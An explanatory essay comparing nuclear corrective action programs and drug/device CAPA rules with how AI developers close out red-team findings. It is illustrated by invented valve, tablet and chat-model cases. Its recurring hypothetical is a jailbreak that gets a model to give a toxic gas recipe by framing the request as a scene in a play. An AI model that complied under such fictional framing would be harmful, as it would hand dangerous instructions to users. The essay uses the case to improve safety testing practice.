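# Nuclear corrective action programs and pharmaceutical CAPA as models for closing out AI test findings

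## What does it mean to close out a finding, and why compare AI testing with nuclear plants and drug makers?

Nuclear power plants use corrective action programs to record, rank, assign and track problems until they are corrected. Makers of drugs and medical devices have an equivalent called corrective and preventive action (CAPA). In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) enforces the federal rules for the plants' programs, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces those for CAPA. AI developers also record problems, called findings. Many come from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system behave harmfully or to get past its safeguards, so that weaknesses are found before others exploit them. Closing out a finding means recording a decision that it requires no further action.

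That decision can rest on very little evidence. In a hypothetical case, a red-teamer finds that a chat model refuses a plain request for a toxic gas recipe but provides it when the request is written as a scene in a play. The developer adds this prompt and a few dozen rewordings to the model's training data, confirms that the model now refuses all of them, and marks the finding fixed. Five months later, the company releases a new model, and the old prompt works again.

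Calling the finding "fixed" implied four things, and only two were true. The developer had repaired the instance, since the old model refused the prompt, and had carried out the planned action by adding the new examples to the training data. But the cause was still there. Suppose the cause was that the company's standard safety data contained almost nothing phrased as fiction. The developer added the new examples to one model's data but not to the standard set, so the next model started with the same gap. Nor had anyone established that the action worked, because the only test used prompts the model had just trained on.

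The developer may not have needed to find the cause of every bad answer. The Global Harmonization Task Force's *Quality management system* (2010), guidance from a voluntary group of device regulators and manufacturers, lets a manufacturer stop at the repair when a problem carries little risk or is unlikely to recur. If the problem does recur, the manufacturer should look for the cause. The developer's mistake may have been only that it used the same word for repairing a bad answer and for removing its cause, so nobody reading the record later could tell which it had done.

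Joe Tartal, an FDA branch chief, draws the same distinction in *Corrective and Preventive Actions*, a training talk for device makers, using a misspelled word on a slide. Fixing the word is a correction. Working out why misspellings get through and adding a spell-check to his preparation is a corrective action. If he adds the spell-check before making any slides, because he has seen misspellings cause trouble for another group, that is a preventive action. But a spell-check may change words that were right, so a firm has to confirm that its action works and does not damage the finished product. The AI counterpart would be a model that has learned to refuse the play about poison gas but now also refuses harmless crime fiction.

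Carrying out an action and finding out whether it worked are separate jobs too, and firms fail at both. Tartal describes companies in several industries that investigated a problem, chose the right action and then never implemented it. In audits, he also saw "training" listed repeatedly as the corrective action while the problem remained, which made him doubt that anyone had looked hard for the cause. The flow chart in *Problem Identification and Resolution for New Nuclear Power Plants During Construction* (2009), by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the American industry's trade body, has one box for verifying that staff implemented the action and another for determining its effectiveness, with "not effective" as a possible result. The guidance calls for the effectiveness check only on significant problems.

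### The terms, with examples

The examples below are invented, and deliberately ordinary.

| Term | Meaning | Nuclear plant | Drug or device factory | AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | A recorded observation that a product, plant or model fails, or may fail, to meet a requirement or expectation | A technician logs a valve that closes too slowly | A laboratory logs tablets that dissolve too slowly | A red-teamer logs a prompt that gets past a refusal |
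| Correction | Repair of the instance found, without any action on its cause | Mechanics replace the valve's worn spring | The firm rejects the batch | The developer blocks the prompt |
| Corrective action | Action on the cause of a problem that has occurred, so that it does not recur | The plant shortens the replacement interval that let the spring wear out | The firm limits the press force that made the tablets too hard | The developer adds fiction to the standard safety data |
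| Preventive action | Action on the cause of a problem that has not yet occurred | Another company's plant shortens its interval before any valve slows | Another firm limits its press force before any batch fails | A competitor adds fiction to its data before its own model fails |
| Extent of condition | How far the same problem exists in other equipment, batches, processes or models | Mechanics inspect every valve with the same spring | The laboratory tests other batches from the same press | Testers try the prompt on the developer's other models |
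| Effectiveness review | A later check that a completed action stopped the problem | Engineers time the valves again after a year | The laboratory compares the next twenty batches with the old ones | Testers attack the next model with fresh fictional prompts |
| Trending | Analysis of many findings together to detect repetition or a shared cause | An engineer notices the fourth slow valve in a year | An analyst notices that rejections have doubled | An analyst notices that a third of findings involve role-play |
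| Closure | The recorded decision that no further action is owed | A manager signs off the valve's record | The quality unit, a group separate from production, signs off the investigation | A safety lead marks the entry closed |

For the Global Harmonization Task Force, whether a fix is corrective or preventive depends partly on which quality system it falls under. A manufacturer that applies a fix at several sites under one quality system is taking corrective action, even if only one site had the problem. Applying the same fix under a different quality system, where the problem has not appeared, is preventive action. By this reading, a developer with one quality system for all its models would be taking corrective action when it fixed a related model that had never failed. The task force also avoids the acronym CAPA, because people had wrongly taken it to mean that every corrective action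 must come with a preventive one.

When reviewers check the extent of condition for a significant problem, the Nuclear Energy Institute wants them to ask how far the cause extends as well as how far the visible fault does. The question about cause matters a good deal for AI. In the toxic gas case, trying the prompt on every model then in service would have shown how far the fault extended, but it would have missed the next model, which did not exist yet. Asking which training data had the same gap would have led reviewers directly to the standard set.

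### Where the rules came from

The nuclear rule grew out of several years of failures. Marc Meyer's *History of 10CFR50, Appendix B* (1993), written for the nuclear consultancy CER Corporation, attributes a partial meltdown at the Fermi 1 plant in October 1966 to an unauthorised design change. Small demonstration reactors elsewhere were receiving heat exchangers with defective welds and leaking tubes. At the time, no federal regulation required a plant's builder to have a quality assurance program.

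The gap embarrassed the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, in September 1968, at hearings on a construction permit for the Zion plant in Illinois. A licensing board asked what criteria the commission used to judge the applicant's quality program, and it had none ready. Board member John Buck had just visited another of the utility's construction sites, where the forms gave way and wet concrete poured over the workmen. He asked how Zion's procedures would have handled that. The utility doubted they would have covered it, because it believed such a failure could not weaken the finished building. Another board member, Steward Forbes, asked who decided what was important, and when he heard the answer he called the arrangement a "trust me" type of program. The utility did not get its permit until late December, after it had rewritten its quality documents and commission staff had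 inspected the work. Even then, the inspectors rated its corrective action procedures unsatisfactory and accepted a promise to change them.

The commission issued its quality criteria on June 27, 1970, as Appendix B to Part 50 of Title 10 of the federal regulations, and they became mandatory a month later. CER Corporation traced about 38 percent of the requirements to an internal standard for the commission's own reactors, 29 percent to a military specification for defence contractors and 8 percent to NASA. Bill Morrison, the principal author, and his supervisor Bob Minogue told Meyer that they had considered the procedures for nonconforming items and corrective action the "heart and soul" of the regulation. They said this more than twenty years later, but it is consistent with the reaction at the time, when an industry advisory committee objected to those requirements because they went beyond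 existing practice.

The corrective action requirement, Criterion XVI of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Quality Assurance Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants and Fuel Reprocessing Plants*, is three sentences long. It requires the licensee, the company licensed to run the plant, to promptly identify and correct every "condition adverse to quality", which includes failures, malfunctions, deficiencies, deviations and defects in safety-related equipment or work. For a significant condition, meaning one that could seriously affect safety if left uncorrected, the licensee must also determine the cause, act to prevent a recurrence, and report all of this to management. Criterion XVI does not mention trending or a later effectiveness review. Guidance and practice added those, along with the condition report, the entry that first logs a problem in a plant's corrective action program.

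Drug manufacturing rules are older. The Federal Register (1996) dates the first set to June 20, 1963, with major revisions in 1971 and 1978. The version of September 29, 1978, took effect the following March and is the basis of today's rule. Manufacturers had complained that the draft told them how to do things when it should have told them what to achieve. The Commissioner replied in the notice announcing the final rule, FDA's *Current Good Manufacturing Practice in Manufacture, Processing, Packing, or Holding*, that with few exceptions the rule set out the "what" and left firms great latitude over the "how".

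Device makers also got their first manufacturing rule in 1978. The FDA published a thorough revision on October 7, 1996, and this quality system regulation, which included a section on corrective and preventive action, took effect in June 1997. FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026) explains that a rule built on the international standard ISO 13485 replaced it on February 2, 2026. The 1996 rule never defined correction, corrective action or preventive action, so Tartal had to take his definitions from the international quality vocabulary, ISO 9000. The new rule incorporates that vocabulary by reference.

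### What the regulators can do

A firm that leaves problems open breaks these rules even if no one has been harmed. Under section 50.100 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the NRC can revoke, suspend or modify a firm's licence for violating its regulations. The NRC also imposes fines. CER Corporation reports that seven utilities paid penalties for breaching the purchasing requirements of Appendix B after counterfeit and fraudulent parts were found at 72 of 113 operating plants in the late 1980s.

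Under the federal drug statute, a drug counts as adulterated if the methods, facilities or controls used to make it do not conform to current good manufacturing practice, even if the tablets themselves are perfectly good. This definition gives the FDA leverage, because shipping an adulterated drug or device across state lines is illegal, and the government can prosecute or ask a court to seize the goods or halt production. When Tartal gave his talk, the agency reviewed corrective and preventive action in every routine device inspection.

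### Why compare them with AI testing

AI developers have many small test failures and few or no catastrophes to learn from. Nuclear operators and drug makers are in a similar position most of the time. A nuclear plant may run for decades without a serious accident while its staff log slow valves and missing signatures, and its corrective action program exists to draw safety information from these minor problems. The Nuclear Energy Institute says the aim of trending is to catch patterns before a major problem develops. Teams that run red-teaming at scale would like to do the same, but this depends on small failures sharing causes with large ones, which is plausible for a mechanical part such as a worn spring and much less certain for a language model.

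The comparison is also practical. Nuclear plants and drug makers have spent decades on questions that an AI developer faces as soon as its list of findings gets long, such as which problems deserve a search for the cause and who may declare one finished. Both industries have written down their answers, and regulators have had time to learn where firms cheat or become less diligent.

The main difficulty is that an AI model has no full written specification to deviate from. The Global Harmonization Task Force defines a nonconformity as the non-fulfilment of a requirement, and expects acceptance criteria to come from specifications that the firm typically set during design. Appendix B likewise requires a plant to translate its design bases into specifications and drawings, and to test against the limits in its design documents, so the slow valve is judged against a limit written down before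 it was installed.

A developer's policy that its model must not explain how to make toxic gas will not settle every case. Suppose a character in the play warns another never to mix two named cleaning products. One tester might log this as a finding, while another sees sensible safety advice. Correction, extent of condition and trending all depend on deciding whether the model failed. If the testers can't agree on that, they will have trouble agreeing on whether the failure has stopped, or whether next month's odd answer is the same problem or a new one.

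The older industries have faced milder versions of this problem. Appendix B allows acceptance criteria to be qualitative. The Global Harmonization Task Force concedes that the thresholds for escalating a problem may be hard to define at first for new technology, and advises manufacturers to set aside resources for revising them as data come in. Tartal suggests working from a baseline. If a process normally rejects 5 percent of its output and the rate rises to 10, something has changed and the firm should investigate, even before it knows what is wrong. An AI developer could similarly track how often a fixed set of attacks succeeds. But the device maker in Tartal's example established its 5 percent while validating a process meant to make the same product every time, whereas an AI developer changes the product with each new model.

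## How does a nuclear plant take a problem from first report to closure?

Criterion XVI, the corrective action rule in Appendix B, requires a plant to correct every condition adverse to quality. It requires the plant to find the cause and prevent recurrence only when the condition is significant, so a plant can lawfully close an ordinary problem without knowing why it happened.

The second tier takes the most work, but Criterion XVI does not define "significant" or specify how many days "promptly" allows. Plants settle both in their own procedures. The usual definition of "significant", from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' quality standard NQA-1, covers serious effects on operability as well as on safety. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) set out the common steps in NEI 08-02, its 2009 guide for plants under construction. Operating plants use similar steps.

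The slow valve from the earlier examples, with a few invented details, can illustrate all of them. It sits on a pipe that passes through the wall of the containment building, the thick concrete shell around the reactor. Air pressure holds the valve open. In an accident, the control system releases the air and a spring pushes the valve shut, so that radioactive steam cannot escape along the pipe. A second valve of the same type sits on the other side of the wall as a backup. Each must close within 10 seconds, but in a routine test on the night of March 3, the inner valve takes 14 seconds.

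### The first report

Anyone on the site can report a problem. The Nuclear Energy Institute makes each person responsible for reporting any situation that needs further review, evaluation or action. This threshold is deliberately low, so the person reporting doesn't have to know whether the problem is serious or breaks a requirement. Workers who don't trust this route can go to the quality staff, an employee concerns program or the NRC.

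The technician opens a condition report and, without guessing at the cause, writes: *Inner valve closed in 14 seconds. Limit is 10. No visible damage. Timer last calibrated January 9.*

The line about the timer matters because the guide calls for a documented evaluation if a later calibration shows that an instrument was out of limits. The evaluation covers earlier results obtained with the instrument and the items that passed because of those results. If the timer had been out of limits, the review would have extended to every valve timed with it.

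Because the threshold for filing a report is low, a single operating plant commonly opens thousands a year, though this is a rule of thumb and not a current statistic. A high count is hard to interpret, because the plant may be in poor repair or its staff may report everything.

### Can the equipment stay in service?

When a problem is reported at an operating plant, someone has to decide within hours whether the reactor can keep running before the problem is resolved. The plant's licence includes technical specifications, which list the equipment that must be able to do its safety job and state how long the reactor may run without each item. A senior licensed operator on shift reads the condition report and makes an operability determination, a judgment on whether the equipment can still perform its specified safety function. The operator usually has to make this judgment before anyone knows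 the cause, using the information available at the time. NEI 08-02 leaves this subject to separate NRC guidance, which is reasonable because it covers plants that do not yet have fuel in the reactor.

The valve has missed its limit, so the shift manager declares it inoperable. In this example the licence gives him four hours to block the pipe some other way. He writes: *Inner valve inoperable at 02:10. Shut outer valve and cut off its air supply at 03:25.* The reactor stays at full power because the pipe isn't needed for normal running.

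If the valve had taken 9 seconds instead of its usual 6, he could have called it degraded but operable and left it in service while engineers looked into it. The condition report would have stayed open either way, because the plant decides whether equipment may keep running separately from whether it has finished with the problem. A sound decision about keeping equipment running can make people slow to finish the rest, since the valve no longer seems urgent once the pipe is shut.

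### Screening

Later that morning the report goes to a committee, which the Nuclear Energy Institute calls a "screen team". The committee decides whether the problem is a condition adverse to quality. If it isn't, somebody has to document why. If it is, the committee uses six criteria from the guide to consider how significant it might be.

| Criterion | What the committee notes about the valve |
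|---|---|
| Effect on the health and safety of the public, or on the environment | In an accident, steam could leak for a few extra seconds |
| Effect on the reliability, availability or maintainability of equipment | The pipe stays shut until mechanics fix the valve |
| Importance of meeting regulatory commitments | The licence contains the 10-second limit |
| Consequence of recurrence | Small if one valve is slow, larger if both are |
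| Extent to which the condition may apply elsewhere | The outer valve and 22 others use the same spring |
| Effect on the acceptance tests that a new plant must pass | None, because this plant is already operating |

The criteria, which have no scores or weights, identify conditions that need a closer look. Qualified staff then decide whether each condition is significant. NEI concedes that no list can cover every circumstance and that managers will have to use discretion. Two competent committees could therefore rank the same valve problem differently.

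The problem is a significant condition under the fifth criterion. The outer valve was not due for testing until the following week, but the plant computer logged a closing time of 13 seconds when the operators shut it during the night. The plant has two valves on the pipe in case one fails, but neither closed within the 10-second limit. The committee writes: *Both valves exceeded 10 seconds. Significant condition. Cause analysis due April 2.* It also checks whether the plant must report the problem to the NRC under separate rules.

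If the outer valve had closed in 6 seconds, the committee might well have sent the report to the maintenance department. Mechanics would have changed one spring, and the plant would have closed the report without looking for a cause. This shorter branch of the NEI flow chart has three steps: document why the condition is not significant, send it to the ordinary work process for correction, and close it.

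The guide also gives long tables of examples, often ranked by how far an error has progressed before someone catches it. If a purchase document omits a quality requirement and the buyer notices before sending it, staff can correct it in the course of their work. If the supplier has already begun the job, the error needs further evaluation. If workers have installed a substandard part from the supplier, the error is significant. Software faults follow a similar pattern. A fault confined to a program that nobody has used yet stays in the lowest class, while a serious error in a released program that engineers relied on for a safety-related design goes in the highest. Some problems, such as falsified quality records and apparent sabotage, are significant at any stage.

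This ranking is sensible because an error caught early has done little damage and the checks have worked. Its weakness is that people can also catch errors early by luck. The omission in the purchase document may have the same cause whether the buyer notices it that afternoon or a year later, but only the late discovery is sure to trigger a search for that cause. NEI's remedy is to have staff document minor cases well enough for someone to spot a pattern later.

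### Cause and extent

The plant has to determine the cause of a significant condition, but the amount of work varies. The Nuclear Energy Institute accepts that some causes are obvious and need no rigorous analysis. For more complex conditions, it wants a person or team trained in a structured method of finding causes to investigate, and management to review the result.

The valve shows why the method matters. Mechanics remove both springs and find them weak, and "old springs" would be an easy place to stop. The team asks instead why springs this weak were still in service. The plant replaces them every 12 years, an interval that an engineer once worked out for a room at 30 degrees Celsius. These two valves sit beside a steam pipe, where it is closer to 55. The team writes: *Heat weakened the springs. The 12-year interval assumed a cooler room.*

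The next step is to check the extent of condition. Staff had already made a rough start on this, because NEI wants them to consider as soon as they identify a problem which other items it may affect, in case they need to stop work under way. Mechanics time the other 22 valves that use the spring and find three slow ones, all in hot rooms. The team then checks where else the same cause applies and finds nine rubber seals whose replacement dates were based on the same wrong temperature. None of the seals has leaked, and a search for slow valves would not have found them.

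The guide also has the team consider relevant experience from other projects. If another plant had already reported springs weakened by heat, the team and whoever set the 12-year interval would need to know.

### Action and verification

The plant can rework the faulty item itself, repair it, or use it as is. "Rework" means bringing the item back to its original requirement, as when mechanics fit a new spring. "Repair", in the guide's sense, means making the item work safely and reliably even though it still does not meet the original requirement. "Use-as-is" means leaving the item alone because it is satisfactory for its intended use.

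The last two would let a plant explain away almost any finding, so the Nuclear Energy Institute attaches conditions. Staff must document a technical justification. If the item departs from a design requirement, the decision must be subject to controls equal to those on the original design, and any required records of the finished plant must show the deviation. Engineers could accept a 14-second valve, but they would have to show that the accident analysis still holds with the slower time, and the plant's records would show that they had accepted it.

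The plant in the example reworks all five slow valves. To remove the cause, it cuts the replacement interval in hot rooms to six years and corrects the temperature data behind its whole maintenance schedule, which takes care of the seals as well. A planner then verifies the actions: *New springs in five valves. Schedule shows six-year interval for all valves in hot rooms. Seal dates revised.*

That leaves the effectiveness review. The guide does not say how long to wait or what counts as success, and the valve is a harder case than it looks. Timing the valves again after a year would prove very little, because any new spring is fast and the old interval would have passed the same test. The engineers therefore measure how much force the new springs have lost. The final entry reads: *Springs lost 2 percent of force in 12 months. Six-year interval allows 15 percent. Effective. Close.*

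If the springs had lost 5 percent, the verdict would have been "not effective", and the team would have had to reconsider the interval or its explanation of the cause. If the committee had treated the slow valve as an isolated problem and sent it to maintenance, nobody would have done this review, and the new spring would have spent another 12 years in the same hot room.

### Open items before fuel is loaded

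A plant under construction accumulates open problems, and someone has to decide which of them can wait until the reactor is running. Fuel loading is the natural deadline because a mistake before then mostly wastes money and time, but once the reactor has run, a mistake may lead to a release of radiation. An AI developer faces a similar deadline when it is ready to release a model and some test findings are still open.

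The Nuclear Energy Institute calls for the plant to switch from its construction process to its operating program no later than 30 days before the scheduled fuel loading date. The plant can switch one system or building at a time. During the switch, the licensee confirms that staff have evaluated every open item and decided whether to move it into the operating program with a date for its resolution. Items can remain open after fuel loading, but NEI asks that someone review each one first so that none carries over by default. A similar review takes place when a safety-related contractor leaves the site, because otherwise nobody might be responsible for its unresolved problems.

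Before a licensee may load fuel at a modern American plant, the NRC must find that the plant meets the acceptance criteria for the inspections, tests and analyses in its licence. When the licensee completes one of these items, it sends the NRC a closure letter and keeps the supporting records on site for inspectors.

That closure is provisional. Under NEI's *Corrective Action Processes for New Nuclear Power Plants During Construction* (third revision, 2010), if the NRC identifies a violation that bears on the acceptance criteria before the company has sent its closure letter, the company must correct the problem and address it in the letter. If the company has already sent the letter, the NRC may require it to reopen the item. The construction-phase process for problems with closed items can therefore continue until the NRC makes its finding, even after everything else has moved to the operating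 program.

Suppose the slow valve had been found at a new plant. If the 10-second limit were among the acceptance criteria, the company would have to fix the valve before loading fuel. If the problem were only an unreadable label, the entry might be: *Replace label. Move to operating program. Due September 30.* Under a comparable arrangement, an AI model would have to pass a fixed set of tests before release, and other findings could stay open if somebody had reviewed each one and given it a due date.

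NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a 2026 proposed rule, identifies Vogtle Units 3 and 4 in Georgia as the only reactors licensed, built and brought into commercial operation under the modern licensing process. When a plant doesn't match its requirements, the company can change the plant or ask the regulator to change the requirements through a licence amendment. Construction of the two Vogtle units involved nearly 200 amendments, some of which had almost nothing to do with safety. For example, the licensee had to request an amendment to edit a bibliography in a document that it could not alter without NRC approval.

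### The dispute over minor problems

Handling every problem through one formal program, even a weak spring or a missing signature, takes a lot of staff time, and both the industry and its regulator have considered limiting which problems enter it. In a staff paper, NRC (1997) outlined an approach for revising corrective action processes, including Criterion XVI, to focus on the risk significance of each deviation.

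The same issue came up with the construction guide, which keeps minor problems in ordinary "work processes", such as inspection or purchasing, and reserves the formal corrective action program mainly for significant ones. NEI's *Responses to NRC Staff Comments* (2009) reports that NRC staff wanted a clearer account of how the two were related. In *Submittal of NEI 08-02* (2010), Bell, NEI's director of new plant licensing, described the understanding the two sides reached at a meeting that January. A company could organise its processes as it liked, provided it still identified, corrected, documented and trended the minor problems and gave the significant ones further evaluation and a cause analysis.

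NEI then tried something similar at operating plants. NEI's *Reduce Cumulative Impact from the Corrective Action Program*, an efficiency bulletin with a target date of December 2016, argued that these programs are strict so that important issues get a thorough resolution. It said that less significant issues could go through other, better-suited approved processes, and that plant managers could use their judgment. NEI presented this as an efficiency measure, but it could plausibly improve safety too, because engineers who spend less time writing up missing signatures have more time to inspect valves.

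The fuller version was a draft technical report, NEI 16-07, which NEI sent to the NRC on May 31, 2017. NRC's *Receipt of Nuclear Energy Institute Draft Technical Report NEI 16-07* (2017) records that NEI considered the draft consistent with NRC requirements, supplied it for information only and did not plan to seek endorsement. NRC staff still attended NEI's industry briefings in Atlanta and Fort Worth and scheduled a public meeting for August, because the agency considers an effective corrective action program integral to safe operation and relies on these programs in its own oversight of reactors.

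NRC staff replied on December 22. In *Observations on the Nuclear Energy Institute's Draft Technical Report NEI 16-07* (2017), they said they did not endorse, accept or reject the draft, and they raised four concerns.

One criticism was that NEI had focused too narrowly on Criterion XVI. Other parts of Appendix B apply to many of the same problems, and rules on physical security and workers' fitness for duty also use the corrective action program. A plant that redesigned its program around Criterion XVI alone could violate these other requirements.

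The NRC also warned that spreading minor problems across several processes could make it harder for the plant and the agency to see adverse trends and the combined effect of a backlog. If the maintenance department logs one slow valve and the testing group logs another, it might take years for anyone to notice that both are in hot rooms. The NRC staff added that moving a problem to another process would not reduce the plant's obligations, because that process would have to meet every relevant requirement of Appendix B. This limits the saving, since a plant that drops the formal program's paperwork for a minor problem still has to identify, correct and record the problem somewhere.

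The third concern was root cause analysis, the most thorough kind of investigation. NEI proposed to reserve it for significant conditions that were high-risk and had an unclear or complex cause. Other significant conditions would get a lighter investigation. The NRC replied that an inadequate analysis could leave the cause uncorrected, which would violate Criterion XVI.

NEI has a fair point, because Criterion XVI requires a plant to determine the cause but does not specify a method. A full root cause analysis of a problem with an obvious cause would be a waste. The harder case is a significant condition of medium risk whose cause nobody yet understands, which would get the lighter treatment under NEI's matrix. The two slow valves could easily have fallen into that group. In a quick investigation, the team might have stopped at "old springs" and missed both the wrong temperature and the nine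 seals.

The last disagreement was over the meaning of "preclude repetition." The draft said that if a plant could not eliminate a significant condition, or if doing so was impractical, the corrective action must be able to reduce the consequences of a recurrence to an acceptable level. The NRC responded by quoting the rule, which requires "corrective action taken to preclude repetition" and makes no exception for impractical cases.

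For the valves, precluding repetition means changing the springs before heat weakens them. Mitigation would mean accepting that the springs will sometimes be weak and training an operator to shut a hand valve as well. The public might be equally safe either way, as long as the operator remembers to shut the valve, but with mitigation the plant has planned for the failure to happen again. NEI's wording is easier to defend for problems that no plant can stop at the source, such as debris in the river that supplies its cooling water, and the NRC's letter contains no advice on those. Still, NEI had moved towards the stricter language seven years earlier, when it changed "preventing recurrence" to "precluding repetition" of significant conditions in the 2010 revision of its construction guide.

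### What plants do now

The 2017 exchange did not change Criterion XVI, which still binds operating plants. NRC inspectors check how plants apply it, but plants have some freedom over where they handle minor problems. NEI kept encouraging plants to simplify their programs. Its bulletin *Improving the Effectiveness of Issue Resolution to Enhance Safety and Reliability*, which has nearly the same title as the disputed draft, calls for station leaders to adopt common practices and tools that reduce the program's administrative burden. It is unclear how many plants have done so, or how many minor problems now bypass the formal program.

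A larger change may come from a package of 17 measures that, according to Power Magazine, the NRC proposed on July 1, 2026. One measure would create Appendix T, a voluntary alternative to Appendix B. The NRC was responding to complaints that Appendix B is inflexible, has had no substantive update since 1970 and does not explicitly address software. Only applicants for new plants that repeat a design already built and operated elsewhere could use Appendix T, so the rule would not change for plants already running.

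Appendix T would require a process for identifying and controlling failures, and corrective action would have to include preventing recurrence. The NRC's summary of that requirement has no separate tier for significant conditions, although applicants would scale their quality requirements as a whole to the equipment's importance to safety. The agency based the text on ISO 19443, an international nuclear standard that adapts the general quality standard ISO 9001. The NRC's examples of good controls include structured approaches to "corrective and preventive actions", the term that drug and device makers already use.

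## How do drug and device makers investigate and correct a defect?

Drug makers and device makers both talk about CAPA, but they work under separate rules. The drug rule centres on the batch. When a test result or production record looks wrong, the firm has to investigate and decide whether it can sell that batch. The device rule instead requires firms, such as makers of insulin pumps or heart monitors, to have procedures for finding and removing the causes of quality problems.

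### What the drug rule requires

A federal regulation, 21 CFR § 211.192 (*Production record review*), requires drug makers to thoroughly investigate any "unexplained discrepancy" and any failure of a batch or its ingredients to meet a specification, even if they have already distributed the batch.

A discrepancy can arise even when no test fails. Suppose a firm mixes enough powder for 100,000 tablets and the press turns out 104,000. Even if every tablet in the sample passes, the firm has to explain the count if it is above the limit in the production instructions. The tablets could be too light, or the press could still have contained some of the previous product.

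Unlike Criterion XVI, Section 211.192 has no lower tier for ordinary problems, although the word "unexplained" partly serves the same purpose. If an operator drops a tray of tablets and records it, the shortfall has an explanation and the firm can move on. This is sensible, but it also gives a busy firm a reason to accept the first explanation it finds.

The investigation must extend to other batches of the same drug, and to other drugs, that may have been associated with the problem. The regulation itself requires this extent of condition check of drug makers, whereas nuclear plants take it from industry guidance. The firm must also keep a written record of the investigation, including its conclusions and "followup".

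The quality unit, which is separate from production, makes the final decision on the batch. Under eCFR's *§ 211.22 Responsibilities of quality control unit*, it can approve or reject ingredients, containers, labels, half-finished material and finished drugs, including drugs that another company makes for the firm under contract. It also approves or rejects procedures and specifications that affect a drug's quality, and can check that any errors in the production records were fully investigated. Section 211.192 requires the unit to review and approve all of a batch's records before the firm releases the batch.

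Section 211.192 does not mention corrective action, so a firm could follow it literally by investigating thoroughly, recording its conclusions and changing nothing. FDA closes this gap with a footnote in its guidance *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022), which describes the need for corrective and preventive action as "implicit" in the duty to investigate. FDA made the duty to correct explicit in the separate rules it wrote for medical gases in 2024, which require firms to investigate and "take appropriate corrective actions" (reprinted in CustomsMobile, 2024).

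The fuller account of CAPA for drugs is in ICH Q10, a model quality system from the international body that harmonises drug makers' technical requirements. FDA adopted it as guidance in *Q10 Pharmaceutical Quality System* (2009). According to *New CAPA Guidance Published*, a notice for the industry, Q10 calls for a CAPA system that responds to complaints, deviations, recalls, monitoring results and observations from audits and inspections, and investigates them to find the actual cause. Under Q10, firms should also match the effort to the risk and evaluate whether their actions worked. Unlike section 211.192, Q10 does not bind drug makers, who may depart from guidance if they meet the regulation some other way.

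### When a laboratory test fails

A failed laboratory test illustrates the drug rule well because the firm can attribute the failure to either the drug or the test. An assay measures how much active ingredient the tablets contain, as a percentage of the amount on the label. In an example from the FDA guidance, the acceptable range is 90.0 to 110.0 percent and a batch measures 89.5 percent.

FDA divides the investigation into two phases, the first of which is limited to the laboratory. The analyst should keep the test solutions because they are the best evidence of what happened. Retesting the same solution may give a different reading if the instrument had a momentary fault. The supervisor, who should start without assuming a cause, reviews the method with the analyst and checks the calculations, instrument and chemicals.

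When an error is obvious at the time, such as a spilled sample, the analyst should record it immediately and stop the test. FDA objects to finishing a test that the analyst already expects to throw out just to see the result. An analyst who did that could choose to report the spill only if the batch failed.

If the laboratory finds clear evidence of its own error, it invalidates the result and replaces it with the result of a retest, but keeps the original data on file. The error also needs corrective action. FDA expects laboratory errors to be relatively rare, and frequent ones suggest poor training, badly maintained instruments or careless work.

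In the example, the laboratory finds nothing wrong. FDA does not let the firm blame analyst error in that case, so the investigation enters its second phase and extends to the factory. The quality unit leads it and brings in manufacturing, maintenance, engineering and any other department that might be involved. They review the production records for a possible cause, check whether the problem has occurred before, and consider how it might affect batches already on sale. The written record must cover all of this, along with any corrective action.

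The second phase often includes more testing. In a retest, the laboratory tests more of the original sample, preferably with a second analyst at least as experienced as the first. In a resample, it tests other units from the batch. Resampling is harder to justify because FDA expects evidence that something was wrong with the first sample.

### Testing into compliance

Retesting is also an easy way to cheat. FDA inspectors have found firms that test a sample repeatedly until it passes and disregard the failures without scientific justification. The agency calls this "testing into compliance" and considers it a violation of good manufacturing practice.

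Retesting until a result passes works because measurements vary. Suppose the tablets contain 89 percent of the labelled amount, and the assay's random error has a standard deviation of one percentage point. Each test then has about a 16 percent chance of reading 90 or higher, which is a pass. If the firm can stop at the first pass, its chance of getting one within n tests is 1 − 0.841ⁿ. That is 50 percent after four tests and 82 percent after ten, even though the tablets have not improved.

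A chat model's answers to the same request also vary. If a model gives the toxic gas recipe five times out of six, a tester who keeps asking will soon get a refusal, and a record of only that last answer would show a pass.

FDA requires the firm to set a maximum number of retests in advance, in a written procedure, based on how variable the test method is. The firm may not change that number after seeing the results. When it reaches the limit, it evaluates the batch. If the results are still unsatisfactory, it must reject the batch or hold it for further investigation.

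### The Barr ruling

Much of this goes back to a court case against Barr Laboratories, a drug maker with plants in New Jersey and New York. FDA investigators criticised Barr's failure investigations in 1989 and again in 1991. In February 1992 they listed 75 criticisms at one plant and 47 at the other, many of them repeats. The government sued for an injunction that June, and Judge Alfred Wolin ruled on February 4, 1993.

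In *United States of America v. Barr Laboratories Inc*, heard in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey, the government and Barr disagreed about what counts as a failure. The government argued that a batch fails if a single result is out of specification, unless the firm can invalidate that result. One of its experts accepted that this would apply to one bad tablet in a million. Barr did not count a result as a failure until further tests had confirmed it.

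Wolin thought the government's position "extreme". He held that a result caused by a laboratory error was not a failure of the batch, and that scientific judgment had a place in the decision to release it. He also accepted that a laboratory cannot always identify an analyst's mistake.

But Wolin also criticized Barr's procedure. If Barr's laboratory could not explain a bad assay, two more analysts retested the sample. If both retests and the average of all three results passed, Barr released the batch. Under this procedure, Barr would have released tablets with results of 89, 91 and 91, even though the differences might be no larger than the instrument's error. One of Barr's own experts rejected the practice of discarding a bad result because of two good ones. Barr pointed out that other firms did the same, and Wolin replied that industry practice also had to comply with the regulations.

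Wolin declined to set a number of retests. A firm has to retest enough to tell an anomaly from a reason to reject the batch, and its procedure must include a point at which testing stops. An FDA inspector had testified that three passes out of four, or five out of six, would not be enough, but that seven out of eight possibly would. He also required firms to complete every failure investigation within 30 business days of the problem, a deadline that does not appear in section 211.192.

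FDA sent a summary of the ruling to its district offices in the spring and added the relevant parts to a revised guide for laboratory inspections that August, according to Pink Sheet's *Quality Control Lab Data Must Be Retained by Pharmaceutical Firms*.

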